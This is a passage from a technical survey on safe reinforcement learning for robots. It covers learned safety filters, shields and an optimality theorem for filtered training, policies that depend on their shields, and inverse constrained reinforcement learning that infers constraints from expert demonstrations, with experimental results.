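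During training, λ fell steadily, including in three runs on a real cart and pole in which the policy learned while a small onboard computer controlled the cart. λ can fall because the policy stays further from the boundary or because p rises, which reduces λ in the same state. Cao and colleagues found that p rose when the target was further from the track's centre, which the failsafe controller steers towards. Part of the fall in λ may therefore reflect a later handover to the failsafe controller and not a policy that stays further from the boundary. The later handover did no visible harm in simulation, where the cart and pole had no violations and a high return.

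### Filters that learn to deviate little

*RECREG* (2026) attributes some unnecessary interventions to a safe region that is smaller than it needs to be. Recovery RL, an earlier method with a task policy and a backup policy, assesses an action's safety by how the two policies would behave together. It can therefore reject an action even when the backup policy alone could have kept the system safe afterwards. *RECREG* bases its safe region on the backup policy instead.

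The filter itself can also learn to intervene less. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter with PPO and leaves the controller unchanged. At each step, the filter receives the system's state and the controller's proposed action, and outputs the action to execute. Its reward includes a fixed penalty for breaking a constraint, a penalty on the squared size of the correction, and a bonus when the correction is negligible. Another bonus for each completed step discourages the filter from ending episodes early to avoid future penalties.

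Like a predictive filter, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, but training determines the constraints. Yin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary predictive filter, which uses a linear model, and with a plain neural network trained on the same reward. The controller was a standard one with added noise, and its average error n determined how dangerous it was. Each table cell gives the share of steps with a violation, then the total squared correction per episode.

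| Task | Predictive filter | Neural network | Learned optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, n = 0 | 0%, 0.00007 | 0%, 1.3 | 0%, 0.07 |
| Balancing a pole, n = 5 | 0%, 175 | 7.4%, 258 | 0%, 164 |
| Balancing while tracking a path, n = 5 | 68%, 693 | 0%, 1,220 | 0%, 189 |
| Regulating four water tanks, n = 5 | 0%, 9.3 | 0%, 55 | 0%, 25 |

In the path-tracking task, the controller broke the constraints more often with the predictive filter than without any filter, when it broke them at only 23% of steps. Yin and colleagues explain that a predictive filter looks only a few steps ahead and can let the system drift into states from which it cannot recover. The learned filter is trained on whole episodes and corrects earlier, so it needs smaller corrections in total. Proactive methods have the same advantage over a shield that intervenes only at the last moment.

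On the water tanks, however, the predictive filter was just as safe as the learned one and made much smaller corrections. It also interfered less when the controller was harmless. Where a good linear model is available, the learned filter is more cautious than the predictive one.

The controller never changes in these experiments, so it becomes neither safer nor more timid, and both the improvement and the risk come from the filter. The learned filter had no violations in 100 episodes of each test, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of episodes. Yin and colleagues also derive a test that can certify a trained filter for every state in a given safe set and every proposal. The test requires the system's exact linear dynamics, so it doesn't cover the nonlinear cart and pole, where the filter did best.

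## Does training behind a shield limit the policy, and can the shield be removed?

A policy that trains behind a shield never experiences the results of an unsafe action. This prevents accidents, but the shield may also block actions the policy needs to try to learn its task well. The policy may also come to rely on the corrections.

### Exploration behind a shield

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* that a filter can restrict exploration so much that a humanoid robot never discovers new or efficient movements. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action even when that action is safe. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that frequent interventions after training can also take a robot far from its intended behaviour.

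But a shield can also make learning easier. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### The optimality theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield does not lower the best achievable return if it never changes a safe action. The proof covers problems in which the agent maximises its expected return and must have zero probability of ever reaching a failure state.

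Let Ω* be the largest set of failure-free states in which some policy can stay forever. An action is safe if it cannot lead out of this set:

A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state is in Ω* }

A filter F turns a proposed action a into an executed action F(s, a). Oh and colleagues call it perfect if it meets two conditions in every state s in Ω*:

- F(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a.
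- F(s, a) = a for every a in A_safe(s).

For the robot 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, a perfect filter must leave every acceleration from −2 to 0 unchanged. It may replace +1.5 with any value in that range, so both projection and failsafe replacement can be perfect filters. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the reward and the filter stay the same over time.

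The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Safety follows by the same induction as for any shield. The combined system is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges here, under the same conditions.

To prove optimality, Oh and colleagues compare two equations for V(s), the best return achievable from state s. With the filter, the agent may propose anything:

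V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Without the filter, it must choose a safe action itself:

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The first condition ensures that F(s, a) is always a safe action, and the second lets the agent execute any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of safe actions. Each equation has only one solution because of the discount factor, so the best returns are equal in every state. If training finds a policy within ε of the best return behind the filter, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

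"Best" here means best among policies that never reach a failure state, so a policy allowed to cut through a hazard could earn more. The theorem also doesn't bound training time, so action aliasing can still slow or stall training. The convergence proofs the theorem builds on cover methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, but generally not the large neural networks that control robots.

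### Over-cautious filters

Most verified shields do not meet the second condition, because their enlarged reachable sets make them reject some safe actions. The maximum in the first equation then covers fewer options, so the best return may be lower.

For example, suppose the robot has to pick up an object 0.1 m from the wall, but its shield assumes that the wall is 0.2 m closer than it is. The robot will never reach the object, however long it trains. If such a shield leaves every action in its own verified set unchanged, the proof still gives the weaker result that the policy can achieve the best return possible within that set.

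An experiment in *FAITH* shows the harm done by both kinds of error. An object on a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward draws it towards points at a distance of 2. The best safe return is known to be −219.37. The table shows the results of training PPO behind three filters, two of which use a simplified barrier function that ignores the limit on acceleration.

| Filter | Return | Safe episodes |
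|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| Simplified, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, PPO's return was nearly optimal. The cautious filter made the return 10% worse, and the permissive one allowed a higher return only because the object left the safe region every time. The system is very simple, but the experiment is close to a direct test of the theorem.

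Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on two harder tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In one task, a car-like robot drives to a goal past pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the robot was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback controller, and accepted the action if the robot came almost to a stop. They trained SAC five times in each configuration.

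The simulating filter allowed no violations in training. The network filter allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the other two.

On the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than unfiltered SAC. An unfiltered policy could in principle drive the same way, so the filter must have made learning easier. One likely reason is that each violation ended the unfiltered agent's episode.

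### The policy without its shield

The theorem guarantees that the policy and filter are safe together, but not that the policy is safe alone. If the filter changes +1.5 to 0, a policy that proposes +1.5 can be just as optimal as one that proposes 0. Without the filter, the policy that proposes +1.5 drives into the wall.

In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, large penalties for corrections prevented the return from collapsing when the filter was removed. However, policies from every version of training still broke constraints without the filter, and the paper advises keeping it.

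*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar dependence in the game Snake, played against an enemy snake. When all agents played without a shield, the agent trained without one did better than every agent trained with one, even those that had lost 100 points for each blocked action. One possible reason is that the shield blocks an action well before the collision it would lead to, which makes it harder for the agent to learn why the action is blocked.

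Yang and colleagues make the strongest case for removing the filter. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a filter based on a control barrier function. They added a penalty that depended on how much the filter corrected the robot's proposed action and how far that action violated the barrier condition. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

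| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Without the filter, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no safety measures. Training with the penalty made the policy much safer when it ran without the filter, and adding the filter during training made little further difference. Adding it helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with a success rate without the filter of 91.7% after training with both and 87.6% after training with the penalty only.

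Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in this way and ran it without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on the robot. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands directed it into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high. But these were demonstrations without failure counts. In the navigation task, removing the filter increased the failure rate from 1% to about 7%, which would be unacceptable for a hard constraint.

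*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually. The shield checks each action with a probability that falls over time, so the agent begins to experience the results of its mistakes. This suits constraints whose violation is unfortunate but not dangerous, because the agent has to break them to learn.

### Constraints that appear after training

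Even a policy that has learned one constraint perfectly needs a shield if the constraints can change. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten et al., 2026) gives the example of a humanoid reaching forward while a ball is just to the left or right of its hand's path. If the policy receives no information about the ball, it has to propose the same movement in both cases, so no penalty can teach it which way to move.

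The CoFiT method keeps the filter and gives the policy information that the filter has already computed: how close the nearest constraint is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes to the action would move the robot away from it. The policy also receives a history of recent corrections, and the reward penalizes actions that need correcting.

Mohnot and colleagues tested this on TWIST2 and SONIC, two existing controllers that make a humanoid follow a given movement. They added obstacles that interfered with the movements and kept the filter on throughout testing. The table shows the share of time spent in violation.

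| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| CoFiT (all of these) | 1.7% | 11.3% |

For both controllers, constraint information helped more than penalties. Violations still occurred with the filter because its model is imperfect and it may relax a constraint when it cannot satisfy all of them. Safety with such a filter therefore depends partly on which actions the policy proposes.

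When a real G1 reached past a basketball, the TWIST2 policy trained without the filter thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of ten trials. With CoFiT, all ten finished, and the time in violation, which includes time inside a safety buffer of about 4 cm around the ball, fell from 47% to 8%. With SONIC, neither version needed an emergency stop, but CoFiT more than doubled the error in following the movement.

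### Games against an opponent

An opponent makes safety harder because it can deliberately force a robot into danger or exploit its caution. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimality theorem to zero-sum games between two robots.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing its own policy alone. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. If it were not, one player could gain by switching to another safe policy. That player could also gain in the filtered game by proposing the same actions, because the filter would leave them unchanged. The theorem does not cover opponents willing to break the safety rules.

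In the experiments, two simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy behind this filter, with no safety term in its reward, and kept the filter on during matches.

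They also added the same filter to policies that had trained without it. The table includes a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. "Early termination" means that training episodes ended at the first violation.

| Training | Race: wins | Race: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
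| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian method | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian method, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but it made both of these methods win much less often in the attack and defence game. According to Wu and colleagues, the policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct.

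They also measured exploitability, or how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. In the race, the strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 0.11 against the policy trained behind the filter, and by 0.54 to 0.75 against the others. The opponents came only from the nine methods in the comparison, so an opponent trained specifically to beat the filtered policy might do better.

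A real robot trained behind the filter played ten rounds against a human in each role. It succeeded in 70% of rounds both as attacker and as defender, and was safe in 80% and 90%, respectively. The next best method succeeded in 50% and 60%. With so few rounds, these differences could be due to chance. A defender trained with CPO was safe in every round but was so cautious that it never stopped the human.

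### Learned filters on a humanoid

*FAITH* trains a filter for machines that are too complex for an exact reachability calculation. It starts from a harm function h(s), which is positive when the constraint is broken and grows with the severity of the violation. A safety critic Q_h estimates the worst harm that will occur after an action, assuming the best possible behaviour from then on:

Q_h(s, a) = max { h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) }

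An action is safe if this value is zero or less. The filter is a second network, which turns a proposed action a into an executed action ã and learns to minimise

‖ã − a‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, ã) + δ)

where δ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises unsafe actions, and its weight λ increases during training. If no safe action exists, the same formula favours the least harmful one, whereas an ordinary projection has no solution.

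*FAITH* tested this on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering protected areas, such as the space around a person. Over 4,096 episodes, it was safe in 99.95% and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in only 80%. A much simpler filter, which limited walking velocity, had almost the same return and was safe in 99.71% of episodes, with about twelve unsafe episodes compared with two.

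Under strong pushes, *FAITH* was safe in 85.5% of episodes and the best simple filter in 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. *FAITH* also had a lower return because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area, and a fall did not count as unsafe.

Tests with parts of the method removed provide better evidence for training behind the filter. In a circling task like that of Oh and colleagues, training the policy without the filter and adding the filter afterwards reduced the return from 19.2 to 9.0. Training a new policy behind a finished filter gave a return of 18.5 with no violations, which supports the idea that engineers can build a filter once and reuse it.

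### Learning the model and filter together

*FAITH* needs to experience unsafe states in training, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a real machine. Dyna-SAuR, a method that Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) present in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, uses a learned model of the machine to avoid most real failures. It starts from a set of recorded data and repeats four steps:

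1. It trains several neural networks to predict the machine's next state. Where they disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. It trains a filter entirely inside this model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. It trains the policy behind the filter, using the model and the real environment.
4. It adds the new real data to the recorded data and starts again.

As the data grow, the model's predictions become certain for more states and the filter allows more actions. The filter therefore blocks some safe actions at first and changes from round to round, so the optimality theorem does not apply.

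The filter draws a boundary through the range of possible actions and allows only the actions on one side. A vector u of length 0 to 1 sets the boundary, and a longer u excludes more actions. For a single action scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a negative u allows all actions up to 1 − 2|u|. The robot near the wall can accelerate at between −2 and 2 m/s², so u = −0.5 allows accelerations up to 0, and u = −0.9 allows them only up to −1.6 m/s². Training rewards the filter for every step without a failure or high uncertainty and penalises the length of u to discourage needless restrictions.

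Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart balancing a pole and a two-legged walking robot, with ten runs each. It had at least 100 times fewer failures in training than an earlier method with a learned filter, a model-based method with no safety measures, and a Lagrangian version of PPO. On the cart, it failed at most once per run.

Dyna-SAuR had the highest return of the safe methods on the cart and a return similar to that of the Lagrangian method on the walking robot. The method with no safety measures had a higher return on both. On the walking robot, Dyna-SAuR's return stopped improving early, probably because the region of certainty grew too slowly in a system with 17 state variables.

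### What a learned filter gives up

A learned filter can accept unsafe actions, so it cannot give a hard guarantee, unlike a verified shield whose model covers the real system's behavior. *FAITH* states that its controller has no formal guarantee of safety or optimality. Eisele and colleagues note that their filter's safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the learned model is accurate.

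Training can make these errors worse, because a policy trained to maximise reward will tend to find high-reward actions that the filter wrongly accepts. In the task with the object on a line, *FAITH* normally had no violations, but when the maximum for λ was cut to a quarter of its usual value, the policy violated the constraint in almost every episode and earned more reward. When the critic no longer received data from a backup controller meant to minimise harm, safety averaged 84% and varied widely between runs.

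A filter can contain learned parts and still check each action properly. The simulation-based filter of Oh and colleagues does this with a learned fallback controller, but it needs an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe. For a car-like robot, that state is a standstill, but a humanoid that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

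## How are constraints inferred from expert demonstrations?

The shields described so far enforce constraints that engineers have already written down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers unwritten constraints from expert demonstrations. For example, it can infer the proper gap for merging onto a motorway from recordings of competent drivers.

An observer infers constraints mainly from the reward that an expert gives up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two bridges. The agent earns more the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is on the fastest route, but the expert takes the upper one. An observer who knows the reward can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion on it. The expert's avoidance of routes slower than its own is not evidence of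 a constraint, because it would avoid them anyway.

### Inferring a reward or a constraint

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, explains an expert's behaviour by inferring the reward the expert pursues. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. For example, Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually narrows the problem by assuming the reward is known and inferring only the constraint. This is reasonable for tasks such as driving, where the goal of arriving quickly is easier to specify than the unwritten rules drivers follow.

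One can also treat the unwritten rule as a penalty and infer its size. The survey by Liu and colleagues shows why the choice matters. Suppose a short route earns a reward of 10 and a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A constraint that forbids some place on the short route explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for passing through that place. If the detour's reward then drops to 8, an agent with the constraint still takes it, but an agent with the penalty returns to the short route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. For a safety rule, the constraint is the better explanation because it holds however much reward is at stake. However, inferring a penalty makes training more stable, according to the survey.

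### How likely the demonstrations are under a constraint

Real experts don't always choose the very best route. Scobee and Sastry therefore use the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 for inferring rewards. It makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, counting only the trajectories that the constraint permits. For a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) and a constraint C:

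P(τ | C) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z(C) if C permits τ, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by Z(C), the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how closely the expert follows the reward. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert's behaviour approaches optimal. The formula is exact only if actions have predictable results.

For N independent demonstrations and β = 1, the likelihood of the whole set D is the product of the single probabilities:

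P(D | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

The numerator is the same for every constraint that permits all the demonstrations, so the most likely of these constraints is the one with the smallest Z(C). That constraint rules out as much as possible of what the expert would otherwise have done, without ruling out anything the expert did.

Suppose there are three routes to a goal, a short one with a reward of −2 and two detours with a reward of −4 each.

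| Route | exp(reward) | Probability if all routes are allowed | Probability if the short route is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.135 | 0.787 | 0 |
| Left detour | 0.018 | 0.107 | 0.5 |
| Right detour | 0.018 | 0.107 | 0.5 |

Each demonstrated detour is about 4.7 times more likely if the short route is forbidden, so five detours are about 4.7⁵, or 2,280, times more likely. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against such a constraint before the demonstrations, they are about 2.3 to 1 in its favour afterwards. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely beforehand, so they choose the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

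The result depends on the assumed β. Assuming a less careful expert, with β = 0.5, lowers the factor from 2,280 to about 73. A single demonstration on the short route would also reduce the likelihood of the constraint to zero.

The likelihood also tends to favour constraints that are too strict. If all five demonstrations used the left detour, forbidding the right one too would multiply their likelihood by another factor of 32. Yet an expert who is free to use both would take the same detour all five times in one case out of 16. Without some limit on the candidates, the constraint with the highest likelihood always forbids everything the expert didn't do.

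### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building up the constraint from small pieces. Each piece forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, meaning a property that several states or actions can share. Their greedy algorithm works as follows:

1. For each piece, it calculates what share of the expert's expected trajectories would violate it at least once, given the constraints found so far.
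2. It discards every piece that any demonstration violates.
3. It picks the remaining piece with the largest share.
4. If adding this piece would hardly improve the match between expected and demonstrated trajectories, it stops. Otherwise it adds the piece and starts again.

The algorithm measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the example with three routes, forbidding the short route reduces the divergence by 1.55, far more than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments. But if all five demonstrations used the left detour, forbidding the right detour would reduce the divergence by a further 0.69, so the algorithm would wrongly forbid it too.

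Finding the best combination of pieces is too slow for large problems. Two pieces chosen greedily are guaranteed to rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and any number of pieces chosen this way will rule out at least 63% as much as the best combination of the same size.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and the expert would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the demonstrations closely, but many were false.

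Scobee and Sastry also tested their algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. They first inferred a reward from people crossing the empty space, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and inferred which were forbidden. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle, but it left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it had already forbidden made visits to them unlikely. It also marked three free squares as forbidden.

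### A neural constraint function

Checking every state and action separately is impossible when they are continuous, like a robot's position and joint torques. The algorithm also needs to know how the environment responds to each action. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues removed both limitations by training a neural network ζ(s, a) to estimate whether action a is permitted in state s, from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). A trajectory's value, ζ(τ), is the product of the values of its steps.

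The network replaces the yes-or-no condition in the maximum-entropy likelihood. With θ for the network's weights, the likelihood then increases in the direction:

E_expert[ ∇θ log ζ(τ) ] − E_policy[ ∇θ log ζ(τ) ]

The first term is an average over the demonstrations and raises ζ where the expert goes. The second is an average over a policy trained under the current constraint and lowers ζ where that policy goes. The terms cancel where the expert and the policy go equally often. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary.

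Because the second term requires a trained policy, inference becomes a loop:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Compare them with the demonstrations, and adjust the constraint to forbid what the policy does and the expert doesn't.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

In the three-route example, the first policy has no constraint and mostly takes the short route. The expert never takes it, so ζ falls on that route. The second policy can then use only the detours, as the expert does, and the constraint stops changing.

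Step 1 requires solving a full constrained reinforcement learning problem, so the loop is slow. Anwar and colleagues save time by updating the constraint several times for each policy. They reweight the old trajectories to account for the changes and stop when the policy is too outdated. The network never outputs exactly 1, so even a faultless trajectory has some cost, and step 1 must allow a small expected cost.

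The loop normally runs in a simulator because the early policies are trained before the real constraint has been learned, so nothing keeps them from violating it. Variants are still in use. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for instance, the constraint is the classifier that best separates the states the policy visits from those the expert visits.

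Anwar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots, the running HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, but the experts were not allowed to go further back than x = −3. The method and an adversarial imitation method both matched the experts' performance. The imitation method trains a network to tell the expert from the agent and adds the network's output to the reward.

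The difference appeared when the constraints learned with Ant were applied to two other robots, a simple point-shaped one and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the constraint from the adversarial method, these robots never broke the rule but earned less reward than robots with no constraint, because the constraint was far too restrictive. With the constraint from the maximum-entropy method, they again performed like experts. A policy that imitates the expert well is therefore weak evidence that the learned constraint is correct.

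In this loop, the policy and the expert visit many of the same safe states, such as the start of the route. The two terms conflict in these states, which slows training and can leave safe states marked as forbidden. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Peng and Billard (2024) address this by first identifying the states that are reliably infeasible, then training the classifier only on those and the demonstrations.

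### Limits on the average

Banning individual states cannot express a budget. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give the example of a rule to use no more than 3 units of energy on average. An expert who uses 2, 3 and 4 units in three episodes follows this rule. A method that looks for a hard per-episode limit would have to set it at 4 or more to permit all three episodes.

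Gaurav and colleagues infer a cost function c instead, with a fixed limit d on its expected total, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Fixing d loses nothing, because doubling both the costs and the limit leaves the rule unchanged. Their method alternates between two steps:

- Policy step: find the policy with the highest return J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, and add it to a list of all policies found so far.
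- Constraint step: change c so that the cheapest policy on the list costs as much as possible, while the expert's own cost stays at or below d.

Any policy with a higher return than the expert's eventually exceeds the cost limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the last policy added to the list behaves exactly like the expert if only one policy achieves the expert's return. The practical version loses this guarantee because it raises the average cost of the listed policies instead of the lowest cost. It also gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's, to reduce the conflict over shared states, but this helped only slightly.

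Gaurav and colleagues compared the learned and true constraints on two small grids and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart. The mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.02 and 0.08 for their method, between 0.11 and 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues, and between 0.12 and 0.31 for the adversarial method. They mostly used the original settings for the method of Anwar and colleagues and acknowledge that it may need more careful tuning for each constraint. Their own method has to train more policies, so it should take longer.

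### A distribution over constraints

A single constraint function does not show how much evidence supports it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn a probability distribution over the constraint's value for each state and action. They use a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. When both parameters are 1, every value is equally likely, as for a state without data. When both are 50, the average is the same, 0.5, but nearly all the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

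The exact distribution over constraints is intractable to compute, so the method uses variational inference, which trains a network to approximate it. The training objective is the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution. The policy must then satisfy constraints drawn at random from the learned distribution, which makes it more cautious where there is little evidence.

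The same paper set up the first common benchmark for ICRL. It includes five simulated robots that must not go past a certain position, and a car in traffic recorded on German motorways. The car must stay below 40 m/s in one version and at least 20 m from other vehicles in another. Nobody knows the exact rules that human drivers follow, so the experts are agents that Liu and colleagues trained with the true constraint. The recordings supply only the surrounding traffic.

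The table shows the share of 100 test runs in which the trained policy broke the true constraint.

| Task | Adversarial | Plain classifier | Maximum entropy (Anwar and colleagues) | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Car, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
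| Car, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The variational method was the best overall in 2022, because it had fairly few violations and high rewards on most tasks. Cars trained with the adversarial method broke the driving rules less often but drove badly. On the distance task, for example, the adversarial method's reward was −17.0, compared with 4.6 for the variational method. But cars trained with the variational method still failed to keep their distance in almost a third of runs, so they had not learned the rule well enough to be useful.

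In further, harder tests, all the methods performed worse when some of HalfCheetah's demonstrations broke the constraint. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply once 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. Small random disturbances to the robot's motion did little harm and sometimes reduced violations, because they led to stricter constraints. Inferring the car's speed and distance rules together did not increase violations but lowered the reward considerably.

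Later methods relax some of these assumptions. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes a confidence level from the user and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. It also shows when there are too few demonstrations to reach the chosen level. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the number of demonstrations needed, with tests on a simulated quadcopter and a real arm with seven joints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption that all experts want the same thing. It groups the demonstrations by the preferences behind them and infers one set of constraints shared by all groups.

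### Human demonstrations

The artificial experts in the benchmark fit ICRL's assumptions better than people do. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard in four Safety Gymnasium tasks. They trained each method three times on 40 demonstrations without violations.

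SafeQIL learns from demonstrations without producing an explicit constraint. A network estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and the estimated return is capped at that of a similar demonstrated step. The agent can therefore recover from a doubtful step by going back to familiar states.

Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost. "No constraint" is SAC trained on the reward alone. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran the maximum-entropy method with two settings, and the table shows the one with the lower cost.

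| Task | No constraint | Maximum entropy | Variational | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 27.5, 49 | −0.5, 43 | 21.9, 63 | 5.3, 34 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8, 392 | 8.2, 34 | 26.3, 5 | 27.1, 29 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press the right button | 19.5, 299 | −15.8, 146 | −14.1, 35 | −3.8, 70 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245 | 1.2, 179 | −9.1, 56 | −0.6, 57 | 7.5, 0 |

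The variational method did very well in the circling task, where the constraint is a simple boundary like those in the 2022 benchmark. Among scattered hazards, it was no safer than an agent without a constraint, and in the last two tasks it reduced the cost only by failing at the task. SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% in every task, but it was far from the human standard of no violations. Its results also varied a lot. In the button task, the cost averaged 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

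Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute the problem to the likelihood, which is calculated over whole trajectories. It can be much too strict because it multiplies the values of all steps, and over a long trajectory even values close to 1 give a product near zero. It can also be too lenient, because a higher reward can offset doubt about whether a trajectory is permitted. With β = 1 in the formula, a trajectory with a value of 0.5 and 0.7 more reward is as probable as one that is certainly permitted.

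The demonstrators' lack of skill may be another reason. In the first task, they earned less than half the reward of the unconstrained agent, and some of that gap probably came from clumsy steering. The maximum-entropy model does not account for clumsiness separately, so the method may infer a constraint where there was only a steering error. The pushing task provides little evidence about constraint inference, since even the unconstrained agent earned only a fifth of the human reward.

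### Learning from safe recordings alone

The usual loop for inferring constraints needs a simulator or a great deal of unsafe trial and error. ICSDICE (2024) avoids both by learning offline from recordings, but some of these come from policies that may violate the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations.

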